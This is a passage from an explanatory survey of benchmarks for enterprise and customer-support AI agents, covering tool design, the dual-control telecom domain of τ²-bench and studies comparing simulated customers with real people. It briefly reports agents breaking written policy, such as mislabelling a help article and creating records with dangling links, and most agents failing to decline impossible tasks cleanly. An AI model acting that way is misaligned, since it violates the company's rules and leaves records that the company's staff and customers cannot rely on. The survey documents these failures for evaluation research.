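Companies tend to enforce a rule in code when software can check it against stored data, such as whether an employee has permission to open a file, whether an item is in stock or whether a gift card covers a price. Written procedures cover consent, exceptions and anything that depends on how a situation arose. Some rules stay in written procedures because they change often or because managers want staff to be able to waive them.

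*ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this division. The research group of ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, built the benchmark by drawing on product documentation and industry experts. In one task, the agent attaches a help article to a customer's case and has to label it "suggested", "applied" or "resolution". The policy requires "suggested" for an article found by automated search. The agent found the article that way but labelled it "resolution". The tool accepted the label because it can check that a label is one of the three, but not how the agent found the article.

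In the same benchmark, overly permissive tools let some agents create personnel records without first looking up the category they belonged to, so the records' category links pointed to nothing. Many production databases would reject such a record, giving the agent a chance to correct it. A builder who wants to predict how an agent will do at a particular company should find out where that company enforces each rule and do the same. If the goal is to compare how well models follow instructions, the builder has reason to leave more of the rules in text for the agent to follow.

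Designers can also leave out tools on purpose. Malay and colleagues included 30 impossible tasks. Some lack a necessary tool, and others conflict with the policy or need something unavailable. The best model declined only 53.9% of these tasks without causing side effects.

### Short lists, large catalogues and discovery

A builder with 13 to 15 tools can describe all of them in the prompt, though this adds to the cost. Input text accounted for about 96% of the cost of running GPT-4o in τ-bench's shop, mainly because of the policy and the tool definitions. Builders of larger environments need another way to present their tools.

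EnterpriseOps-Gym has 512 tools, from 37 for calendars to 93 for IT support. In the standard setting, each run gets only the tools its task requires, as if a perfect search had selected them. Malay and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding 5, 10 or 15 irrelevant tools that looked useful for the task. The model's success rate barely changed, and if anything rose slightly.

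The paper concludes that finding tools isn't the main obstacle. The experiment supports this for 15 extra tools but doesn't show whether it holds for all 512. Planning mattered a great deal for three weaker models, whose scores rose by 14 to 35 percentage points when they were given step-by-step plans written by people.

The benchmark is difficult even when agents are given the right tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score in the original study, at 37.4%. Artificial Analysis independently ran 1,117 of the tasks in July for *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 51%. Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task counts as completed only if every check passes.

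*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent find its own tools. It uses the simulated companies from Eon's generator, described in the previous section. The prompt doesn't list the roughly 290 available tools. The agent starts with three meta-tools: one lists the company's systems, one describes the tools in a chosen system, and one calls a chosen tool. To find a customer's open support tickets, the agent might list the systems, get descriptions of the Zendesk tools, and then call the one that searches tickets.

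All the tools in this benchmark are read-only, so it tests only how well agents find information. Nine models each answered 33 questions three times. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 76.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored lowest, at 42.4%. However, only three of the 36 pairwise differences between models were statistically reliable, and all three involved GPT-5.4 Mini.

Finding the right tool doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty here either. The models averaged 92.6% on questions that required simple filtering, which they couldn't have answered without finding a suitable tool, but only 3.7% on questions that required following several links between records. The limits of 40 tool calls per attempt and 8,000 characters per result may have contributed, since they are tight for a task like adding up the length of every recorded sales call. Gruenbaum and colleagues don't report results with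 the tools listed in the prompt for comparison, so we don't know how much having to find the tools affected the scores.

### Documentation and memory

An agent that writes code needs information about which requests the service accepts, but it doesn't need a list of tools. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) notes that Eon's simulators accept requests through each product's ordinary API as well as through tools. A model may have learned a well-known product's API from its training data.

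Pysklo and colleagues tested how much agents depend on documentation. They ran nine models on Agent-Diff's 224 tasks, which cover four services. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three conditions. In the first condition, the prompt gave little more than the service's name and address, so the agent had to rely on memory or trial and error. In the second, the prompt included the relevant service's documentation, and in the third, it included the documentation for all four services.

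Relevant documentation raised the pass rate by 7.0 percentage points on average, and documentation for all four services raised it by 6.8. A second score gives partial credit but gives zero to any task with unintended changes. Relevant documentation raised this score by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. The effect on the pass rate varied by service, from 14.0 points for Box to 0.5 for Slack.

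Box provided a natural experiment in July 2025 when it introduced an API for organising content into shared hubs, too late for most of the models to have learned about it in training. Relevant documentation raised the partial-credit score by 19.0 points on tasks that used the new API, compared with 3.4 points on other Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Devstral each gained more than 31 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the others.

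The pattern didn't hold for every model. Gemini 3 Flash gained 0.4 points on hub tasks and 7.4 on the rest. The two groups of tasks may also differ in ways other than age. Still, the most likely explanation for the overall result is that the models' training data covered the older parts of Box.

A test that imitates a famous product therefore partly measures what the model remembers about it. This is fine if the agent will work with that product, because the memory will help there too. But the score may overstate how well the agent would do at a company with its own internal software, which no model has seen. Such a company could test agents on a copy with unfamiliar names and formats, and supply the documentation its own developers use. Anyone repeating the Box comparison with current models would need a newer API, since later training data may well include the hubs.

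### What a tool-only test leaves out

A tool-only test doesn't measure how well an agent operates screens. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark for agents that do this, includes 40 tasks in imitations of Salesforce, SAP, Workday and two other types of business application. The tasks involve choosing date ranges, working through nested menus and dragging items across a project board. Good results with tools are weak evidence of these skills, which matter to companies whose older software has no API.

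Tools and policies also omit the workarounds that experienced staff know. τ-bench's airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but it lets any passenger pay for a higher cabin, where changes are allowed. Read literally, the rules allow an agent to upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight. An employee at a real airline would know whether managers accept this or consider it an abuse, but the policy document doesn't specify.

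The employee could also ask someone about an unclear rule. According to *TheMCPCompany*, language models in TheAgentCompany play colleagues whom the agent can consult. In τ-bench, the agent can get help only by transferring the customer to a human, so it cannot check a rule with a supervisor and then finish the job itself.

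## Telecom support, where the customer also acts on the system

In τ-bench's airline and shop environments, only the agent has tools. The customer can explain, refuse or change her mind, but she can't change a record. In technical support, the agent can correct the settings on an account, but only the customer can restart the phone or push the SIM card back in. An environment has dual control if both the agent and the customer can change the system.

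Barres and colleagues built the telecom domain of τ²-bench to test agents under dual control, where both the agent and the customer can act on the system. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that customers in the benchmark's airline and retail domains act only through conversation, so only telecom has dual control in the strict sense.

### Two databases and two sets of tools

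The agent works for a mobile operator whose database contains four customers, nine phone lines and five price plans. The agent has 13 tools, seven for reading and six for writing. It can use them to look up a customer, send a payment request or enable roaming on a line.

The simulated customer has a simulated phone, which is a second database that stores details such as signal strength, SIM card state, the airplane mode setting and each app's permissions. The customer has 30 tools for this phone. Half read its state and half change it. For example, `check_status_bar` returns the icons at the top of the screen, and `toggle_airplane_mode` turns airplane mode on or off.

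The agent can't call the phone's tools or see their results. To learn whether the SIM card works, it has to ask the customer, who calls `check_sim_status` and describes the result in a message. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes a case in which a customer in France wants faster mobile data, but the phone has roaming off and a data-saving mode on. One agent made ten failed attempts to call the phone's tools itself and never fixed the problem. Another asked the customer to turn on roaming, learned from a speed test that the connection was still too slow, and then had the customer turn off the data-saving mode.

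Barres and colleagues had to give the customer tools without making the agent unnecessary. They instruct the simulated customer to call a tool only when the agent has requested an action, to perform one action at a time and never to invent a result. The tools return short, readable text, and the customer's replies have to match it. In their checks, the simulated customer made fewer errors in the telecom domain than in the airline and shop domains.

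Some problems require the agent and the customer to take turns. For example, when the operator has suspended a line because of an overdue bill, the agent checks the bill and sends a payment request, which the customer opens and pays. The agent then confirms that the bill is marked as paid and lifts the suspension, but the phone has no service until the customer restarts it. If the agent ends the conversation after lifting the suspension, the customer is left without service, even though the agent did all its own steps correctly.

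### The two-player model

The earlier formal model had one decision-maker, the agent. Barres and colleagues add the customer as a second decision-maker by using a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process.

On each turn, one player either calls a tool or sends the other player a message. Only the player who calls a tool sees its result, so each player has to choose actions without seeing the other's database.

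In symbols, the model is the tuple

(*S*, {*A*ᵢ}, {*O*ᵢ}, *T*, *R*, *U*, *M*)

where *i* is either the agent or the customer, and

- *S* is the set of states. A state can be written as (*b*, *p*, *h*), where *b* is the operator's records, *p* is the condition of the phone and *h* is the history of the episode.
- *A*ᵢ is the set of actions available to player *i*, and *O*ᵢ is the set of observations that player can receive.
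- *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* × *O* is the transition function, which takes a state and the players' actions and gives the next state and observations.
- *R*: *S* → [0, 1] is the reward.
- *U* is the set of instructions, which includes the customer's script and the agent's policy.
- *M* is the set of possible messages.

A message changes only *h*. A tool call changes *h* and can also change *b*, *p* or both, because the two databases are connected. For example, when the agent calls `enable_roaming`, the line's record changes in *b*, and a phone abroad can then use mobile data. When the customer uses the phone to pay a bill, the bill's status changes in the operator's records.

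The telecom grader mostly checks whether the phone works, so the agent's score depends on a database that it can't read and can rarely change without the customer's help.

### Composing tasks from faults

To build the domain, Barres and colleagues had language models draft a specification and then write the functions, records and tests. They corrected the code by hand until it passed the tests, then repeated the process for the phone. They also wrote a program that generates the tasks.

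The program's basic unit is a fault, such as airplane mode being on. Each fault has three kinds of function:

- Initialising functions create the fault by changing one of the databases.
- Solving functions repair it. These have to be tools that the agent or the customer can use.
- Assertion functions check the final state, for example whether the phone is connected to the network.

Faults that exclude each other, or are alternatives, belong to one group. For instance, a SIM card can't be both missing and locked. To compose a task, the program takes at most one fault from each group and combines the functions of the chosen faults. If group *g* contains *n*_g faults, the number of combinations is the product of (*n*_g + 1) over all groups, where the 1 counts the option of taking no fault from that group. Three groups with two, one and one faults would give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, including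 one with no faults.

The telecom domain has 15 groups, which yield 2,285 tasks after the program discards unsuitable combinations. Each customer calls about one of three problems: no service, poor mobile data, or picture messages that won't send. *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark's code, explains that a picture-message task must contain at least one fault specific to picture messages.

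Barres and colleagues selected 114 of the tasks for the benchmark, balancing the types of problem and the numbers of faults. Of these, 51 have two or three faults, 34 have four or five, and 29 have six to nine.

Some faults have no fix that the agent is allowed to use. If the customer has locked the SIM card by entering the wrong PIN, the agent has to transfer the call to a human. Transferring the call leaves the phone in the same state as doing nothing, so for these tasks the grader also checks that the agent made the transfer. In seven of the 50 telecom tasks in Yang and Shi's sample, the grade depended partly on the actions taken.

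### A task with two faults

The following example combines a fault on the phone with one in the operator's records. It uses the domain's tools and one of its customers, John Smith, who is travelling in France and has no mobile data. His phone's roaming setting is already on.

| | Airplane mode is on | The operator has disabled roaming |
|---|---|---|
| Initialising call | `turn_airplane_mode_on()` on the phone | Set `roaming_enabled` to false for line L1002 |
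| Solving call | `toggle_airplane_mode()`, by the customer | `enable_roaming("C1001", "L1002")`, by the agent |
| Assertion | The phone is connected to the network | A speed test gives the result "excellent" |

Before accepting the task, the program applies both faults and then the solving calls, without a language model playing either side. It has to confirm that the task can be solved, and that it isn't solved before the last call:

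| Calls applied so far | Connected? | Speed test | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both initialising calls | No | No connection | No |
| Customer turns off airplane mode | Yes | No connection | No |
| Agent enables roaming | Yes | Excellent | Yes |

Let *s* be the state after the initialising calls, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ the solving calls in order, and *C* a function that is true when every assertion holds. The two conditions are

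*C*(*g*ₙ(… *g*₁(*s*))) = true

*C*(*g*ⱼ(… *g*₁(*s*))) = false for every *j* from 0 to *n* − 1

where *j* = 0 means that no solving call has been applied.

A check that follows only one order of repairs can miss a fault that has no effect. Suppose a bug let the phone connect even in airplane mode. The check would still pass, because the disabled roaming would keep the task unsolved at the start and after the first repair, and the task would be solved at the end. A builder can catch this bug by leaving out each repair in turn and confirming that the task fails.

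The agent's job is harder than the program's because the agent doesn't know which faults are present. After the customer turns off airplane mode, the signal returns and the phone shows that roaming is on, so an agent might mistakenly look for the remaining fault only on the phone. A troubleshooting procedure in *DUET* (2026) warns that a correct setting on the device doesn't override a feature the operator has disabled. John Smith also has three lines on his account, so the agent has to match his phone number to the right line before it enables roaming.

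### Testing agents without the customer

Barres and colleagues tested four models, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer, and ran each task four times. To find out why agents failed, they also ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the telecom tasks in two other settings:

| Setting | What the agent receives | Who uses the phone's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The policy and the customer's messages | The customer |
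| No customer | The policy and a ticket that describes the problem and what counts as solving it | The agent |
| Known solution | The default information, plus the calls that solve the task | The customer |

Without a customer, the agent has to diagnose the faults and choose the right tools, but it doesn't have to explain anything. If the agent is given the solution, it only has to guide the customer through it.

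The paper includes one task in both of the first two settings. John Smith's phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. In the setting without a customer, the agent read the phone's status, turned off airplane mode, checked the SIM card and reseated it. When the customer was involved, the agent had to request each of those four steps, and the customer made the tool call and reported the result.

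Having to guide a customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points, to 42%. This implies that they would have solved about 52% and 67% of tasks if they had controlled all the tools themselves.

In Barres and colleagues' results, reasoning plays at least as large a role in failures as coordination and communication, although they conclude that those two are critical bottlenecks "over pure reasoning capabilities". GPT-4.1 failed about 48% of tasks even without a customer, and adding the customer raised its failure rate by 18 percentage points. o4-mini failed 33% without a customer, and adding one raised its rate by 25 points.

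The drop also has causes other than poor communication by the agent. An agent working without a customer gets a ticket that states at the outset what counts as a solution, and it reads the phone's exact output. When there is a simulated customer, the customer's own mistakes can also lower the score. The comparison is still useful to a developer, because teaching an agent to give clearer instructions won't fix failures that occur without a customer.

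Giving agents the solution improved their scores, and o4-mini gained more than GPT-4.1. A manual with a more explicit workflow for each problem slightly raised scores in the default and no-customer settings, but lowered them for agents that already had the solution. Barres and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions confused those agents.

Dividing the agent's work among several models doesn't seem to help. Yang and Shi tested a design in which one model planned and talked to the customer, another used the tools and a third advised on policy. In their main analysis, this design scored an average of 28 points lower than a single agent across the airline, retail and telecom domains. The planning model never saw the tool definitions, a design flaw that may explain part of the gap.

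### The number of faults and the type of customer

Success fell as tasks involved more faults or required more actions. In the default setting, it was close to zero for tasks that required more than seven actions. The gap between the default and no-customer settings was 30 to 40 points for short tasks and less than 20 for long ones. Agents without a customer also failed most long tasks, which left less room for a gap, so the smaller gap doesn't show that communication became easier.

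These results are harder to interpret because the number of faults varies with the type of problem. Restoring service took an average of 2.3 actions, fixing mobile data took 4.3 and fixing picture messages took 6.0. Picture messages need working mobile data, which needs service, so an agent may have to find faults at all three levels. All ten tasks with eight or nine faults concern picture messages. A low score on those tasks could therefore come from the number of faults, the difficulty of fixing picture messages or both.

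Barres and colleagues also gave some customers a persona, a short description of who they are. The "easy" customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who knows the basic settings and patiently confirms each step. The "hard" customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and worries that restarting the phone will delete her photos. In a third group of tasks, the customer had no persona.

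Agents tended to do better with the easy customer than with the hard one. Surprisingly, they did about as badly with no persona as with the hard customer, or worse. Each task used only one of the three settings (easy, hard or no persona), so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Running every task in all three settings would separate the two effects, but it would take three times as many runs.

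### From 34% to 99%

In 2025, the telecom domain was difficult for good models. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks, but only 34% of telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest reported telecom score, 49%. It scored about the same on airline tasks, but was less consistent on telecom when it repeated the same tasks.

Those scores are now out of date. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* listed JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. On a set of 114 tasks, 99.1% means one failure.

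Removing the simulated customer could raise these models' scores by only about one point, because scores can't exceed 100%. At least on these tasks, the large penalty for dual control was limited to models from 2025. The tasks are public, so some of the improvement may come from training on them or on similar ones. The telecom score can still identify a weak agent, but it no longer helps a company choose among the best.

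### What generated tasks gain and lose

Generated tasks have a correct answer by construction. When people write tasks by hand, they can overlook a rule or specify a final state that the tools can't produce. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a later release of the benchmark corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks but left the telecom tasks unchanged. However, generating a task this way only guarantees that a sequence of calls repairs the simulated phone, and the same steps might not repair a real one.

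The builder can also control difficulty by adding faults while keeping everything else the same, which tests whether an agent can handle longer problems. Developers can run further tests with the 2,171 generated tasks that were not selected for the benchmark. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generates harder tasks for all three domains.

The many combinations of faults may also make it harder for agents to succeed by reusing old solutions. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents hints drawn from earlier attempts. The hints improved results in the airline and retail domains but slightly lowered them in telecom. According to the paper, this is because a hint rarely fits the exact combination of faults in a new task, and because customers with their own tools are less predictable.

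The generator can only combine faults that somebody has listed, so a broken phone mast or a damaged handset won't appear unless a programmer adds it. The mix of faults is also artificial. Few real callers have six separate things wrong with their phones, and calls about a single fault are probably common, but none of the 114 selected tasks has only one fault. The score therefore doesn't estimate the share of real calls an agent would resolve.

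The operator's database also has only four customers, compared with the shop's 500, and both telecom scripts printed in the paper feature John Smith. An agent therefore gets little practice at finding the right account or dealing with an unusual combination of plans and bills. Adding customers would be fairly easy, because the generator could apply the same faults to them.

A more serious limitation is that Barres and colleagues had language models write the agent's manual from the finished tasks and their solutions. The manual covers the listed faults and often names the exact tool for the customer to use. Human support staff also get calls about problems their manual doesn't mention. A builder could test how an agent handles such problems by removing a few faults from the manual and checking whether the agent finds a safe solution, transfers the call or guesses.

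The simulated phone also makes instructions easier to follow than they would be on a real phone. The simulated customer turns on data roaming with a single tool call, `toggle_roaming`, and has no menus to search. Yet Barres and colleagues write in their announcement of the benchmark that an agent can't just tell someone to turn on data roaming, because it has to make sure the person can find the setting. They acknowledge in the paper that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the knowledge gap between experts and novices. Replacing `toggle_roaming` with separate tools for opening menus and selecting options would better test whether an agent can guide a customer to the setting, because a vague instruction could then lead the customer to the wrong screen.

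## Simulating customers and comparing them with real people

A language model plays the simulated customer, using a hidden script that gives the customer's identity, goal and preferences, and reveals these details as the conversation goes on. If the model plays the part badly, the agent can fail a task it handled correctly or pass one it handled incorrectly.

### The script and the stop signal

A τ²-bench script gives the customer's reason for making contact, what the customer knows and doesn't know, and instructions for the conversation. One retail script is for Ivan Hernandez, who wants to know when his order will arrive. If the order hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. He knows his name, user ID and zip code, but has forgotten his email address.

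Barres and colleagues put the script in the model's prompt, along with general guidelines. The model has to write one message at a time, paraphrase the script, wait for the agent to ask before giving specific information, and treat anything missing from the script as unknown. Once the agent has met the customer's goal, the model ends the episode by writing a stop marker. It has two other markers, one for a transfer to a human and one for a situation the script doesn't cover.

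The model can read the whole script from the start, including requests that a real customer might think of only after being refused. Only the guidelines keep it from mentioning them all at once.

### How simulated customers fail

Suppose Hernandez paid by credit card and his order hasn't shipped. The shop's policy doesn't let the agent cancel a single item, and refunds for cancelled orders go to the original payment method. The agent should therefore leave the order unchanged. Four errors by the simulated customer would affect the result differently:

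| Error | What Hernandez does | Effect on the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing too much | Lists every fallback in his first message | Tends to raise it, because the agent doesn't have to find out what he wants |
| Inventing facts | Makes up an email address | Tends to lower it, because the agent can't find the account |
| Abandoning the goal | Accepts a refund to his credit card | Lowers it, because the agent cancels an order that should have stayed |
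| Ending early | Leaves after hearing that the order hasn't shipped | Raises it here, because the order is unchanged, but lowers it in tasks that require a change |

To measure how often simulated customers make mistakes, Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They counted an error as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

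| Domain | Conversations | All errors | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

At these rates, even a perfect agent would fail about one retail conversation in eight. Barres and colleagues attribute telecom's lower error rate to the simulated customer's tools, which limit what it can do. The overall error rate probably is higher in retail than in telecom, but the difference in critical errors (six in retail, three in telecom) could easily be due to chance.

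The rates also depend on the models. Telecom scores of 99%, reported in the previous section, would be almost impossible if 6% of those conversations had contained a critical error, so the simulated customers in those runs were probably more reliable.

### How the agent's replies affect the customer

Simulated customers make more mistakes when their scripts are long. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* with 500 travel-booking scripts of about 929 words each. A customer might have to book a hotel, then try several trains in a fixed order, then fall back on a taxi. The environment determined in advance which requests would succeed, so almost any departure from the expected sequence was the simulated customer's mistake.

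The model Qwen3-235B followed 72.6% of the scripts correctly when the agent replied only "success" or "failure". In the 137 failed conversations, a judge model found 136 cases of ending early and 152 cases of goal drift, such as skipping an option or trying things in the wrong order. Teja and colleagues didn't check the judge's labels against human ones.

The wording of the agent's replies strongly affected how often the simulated customer followed its script. The same customer followed 62.8% of scripts when the agent named only the task that had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the agent repeated the details of each attempt. In one script, the customer had to try five types of taxi in order. It gave up after three with the less informative agent, but reached the fourth, which was available, with the more informative one. The customer seems to use the agent's replies as a record of what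 it has already tried.

An agent that repeats details may score higher partly because it keeps the simulated customer on track, which complicates comparisons between agents. Real customers may benefit from the repetition too, but they are less likely to forget their original request.

Teja and colleagues reduced the problem by having the customer model write a short record before each message, listing the current task, the options tried, their results and the next step. With the "success" or "failure" agent, the share of scripts followed correctly rose from 72.6% to 93.2%. The standard deviation across five styles of reply fell from 12.4 points to 2.0. However, the method made a smaller model worse, and the details of the record mattered. When the record listed the options tried but not whether the last attempt had succeeded, only 35.0% of scripts were followed correctly. In half the runs,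 the customer booked a taxi and then kept asking for more.

### A comparison with people in four countries

A simulated customer can follow its script exactly and still behave unlike a person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) tested whether simulated customers give the same results as people in τ-bench's retail environment, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

They first ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four customer models:

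| Customer model | Agent's success rate (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

Replacing only the model that simulated the customer changed the score by almost nine points, as much as a developer might hope to gain from a better agent. Sonnet 4.5 may have been a more capable customer, or the public tasks may have been in its training data.

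For the human study, Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer, and grouped the tasks by how many runs succeeded, from none to all five. They chose three tasks from each of the six difficulty levels, 18 in total. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each received four tasks and played the customer in a chat window.

To compare the results, the study adapts expected calibration error, a measure of how far predictions differ from outcomes:

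ECE = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

For difficulty level *i*, *h*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with people, *s*ᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The absolute value prevents an overestimate at one level from cancelling an underestimate at another.

The calibration error for US participants was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The averages over all six levels were much closer, at 50% for simulated customers and 45.2% for US participants, because these errors partly cancelled out.

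The results also differed between groups of people. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages in the US, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3, respectively. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

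The overall dialect gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

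### How far these results reach

The participants were also following scripts, and they made mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. For example, if a participant forgot to request an exchange, the agent failed even if it did everything the participant asked.

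Someone who really wanted to exchange a lamp would be less likely to forget, so the 45.2% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o would satisfy real shoppers. Part of the dialect gap may come from differences in how participants handled the scripts.

The agent was also an older model, GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues chose it because it came out before τ-bench and so couldn't have learned the tasks in training. A current agent may cope better with vague or very short messages.

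The method of assigning difficulty levels exaggerates some of the errors. An agent that can solve a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some tasks probably ended up in the hardest group by chance, so the agent would do better on them in new runs with any customer, human or simulated. This could explain part of the apparent underestimate on hard tasks. It doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% on medium-difficulty tasks, although those figures come from only three tasks.

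Running each task many more times would make the levels more reliable, as would using one set of runs to assign the levels and another to measure the simulated success rate.

### A larger comparison with a newer agent

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the US to play the customers in all 165 of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They based each task's difficulty on results from 31 models that played the customer, so no single model determined it. They also used a judge model to remove conversations in which participants played their parts poorly, though this may also have removed some realistically careless customers.

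The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. That is the highest of 31 figures, so the typical gap is smaller. Still, the result suggests simulated customers continue to make tasks easier for a newer agent.

This may be because people wrote more tersely than GPT-4o. In the transcripts, about 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one retail task, a person identified himself with just a name and zip code and took eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three.

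In an airline task, the agent pointed out that a booking wasn't the New York to Chicago trip the customer had mentioned. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. A person playing the same customer repeatedly told the agent it had the wrong reservation.

Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into an index from 0 to 100. It averages four scores for behaviour, one for calibration and one for how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the agent match people's. For each behaviour, they compare the model's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

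100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

A model scores 100 when its rate equals people's. GPT-4o scores about 7 on short messages, because they make up 1% of its messages and 29% of people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall index score of any model, at 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

A model can reproduce people's success rates without sounding like them. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but had the lowest calibration error in the main results, at 9.6 points. Comparing groups of people with each other gave an error of 8.1 points, so even a perfect simulated customer would show some error in a study of this size. The error of 15.1 in *Lost in Simulation* must also include some chance variation.

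Asking a model to act more like a person doesn't reliably reduce its calibration error. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues limited GPT-4o's politeness, which reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

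### Real conversations, emotions and speech

Another approach is to base simulated customers on real conversations, as RealUserSim (2026) does with profiles of real users. Special training hasn't solved the problem so far. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human, and none scored above 67.2 on the index. One sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. At least three of the four had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a larger model with similar training might do better.

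Researchers also need a fair way to measure realism. *ToolTurns* (2026) compares simulated conversations with ones people wrote for API-Bank, but the assistant and tools also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of simulating the customer. To evaluate *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, two graduate students rated messages for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the goal. Such ratings can identify a customer that sounds odd, but they don't show whether agents would succeed as often with real customers.

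Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, give customers emotions. Their benchmark has 580 tasks in ten domains, including banking, telehealth and travel. It combines 22 emotions with three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust, for 594 possible conditions. In symbols, the customer's message at turn *t* is a sample from

π(· | *u*, *e*, *h*ₜ)

where *u* is the script, *e* is a description of the emotion and *h*ₜ is the conversation so far. The emotion stays fixed during an episode, but the customer can express it differently depending on how the agent behaves. A customer who becomes dissatisfied can also end the conversation, and the agent then fails.

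The choice of customer model had an even larger effect here than in *Lost in Simulation*. The agent GLM-5.3 averaged 51.9% when Qwen3-235B played the customers and 78.6% when GLM-5.2 did. The same four agents led with both customer models, but the top two changed places. GLM-5.3 came first when its predecessor, GLM-5.2, played the customers, but only by about a point, so the change could be chance. Rankings seem more stable than scores, at least when the agents' scores aren't too close.

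Singh and colleagues report that simulated customers made factual errors in 1.1% of failed runs. This rate isn't comparable with the much higher ones in τ²-bench because the two checks were different. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had people look for any departure from the script or guidelines, including in successful runs. Singh and colleagues looked for invented facts in failed runs, and used Qwen3-235B as the judge, the same model that played the customers in their main experiments.

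The benchmark's main scores also don't measure how much harder emotions make the tasks, because every customer in those runs had an emotion. In an analysis of failed runs, agents mostly misunderstood requests or carried out the steps incorrectly. Failure to acknowledge the customer's feelings accounted for less than 1.7% of faults in every domain.

τ-Voice, part of Sierra's τ³-Bench, replaces written messages with speech. It is full-duplex, which means that the agent and the customer can talk at the same time, so the agent has to handle interruptions as well as the task. In May 2026, Barres reported that voice agents had closed most of their gap with text models in about eight months. However, he was comparing them with text models that don't reason before answering, which tend to be weaker at such tasks. Synthetic speech may also be easier to understand than real calls. μ-Bench, a separate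 transcription test, uses 4,270 utterances from real customer calls, which makes it a useful complement.

### Choosing and checking a simulated customer

A builder should run the main comparison of agents with at least two customer models from different developers and report each result separately. If the agents' ranking depends on the customer model, the evaluation can't show which agent is better. Agreement between customer models is reassuring, but it doesn't show that real people would give the same result, since the models may share flaws such as excessive politeness. It's also worth having the customer model keep a record of its progress through long scripts.

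The builder should then audit a random sample of transcripts, including successful ones, because a simulated customer who ends early or reveals too much can produce a false pass. A judge model can check the transcripts first. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) instructs its judge to treat the hidden script as the correct account of what the customer should do, and to ignore the agent's performance. The judge should be a different model from the one simulating the customer, and people should check some of its decisions.

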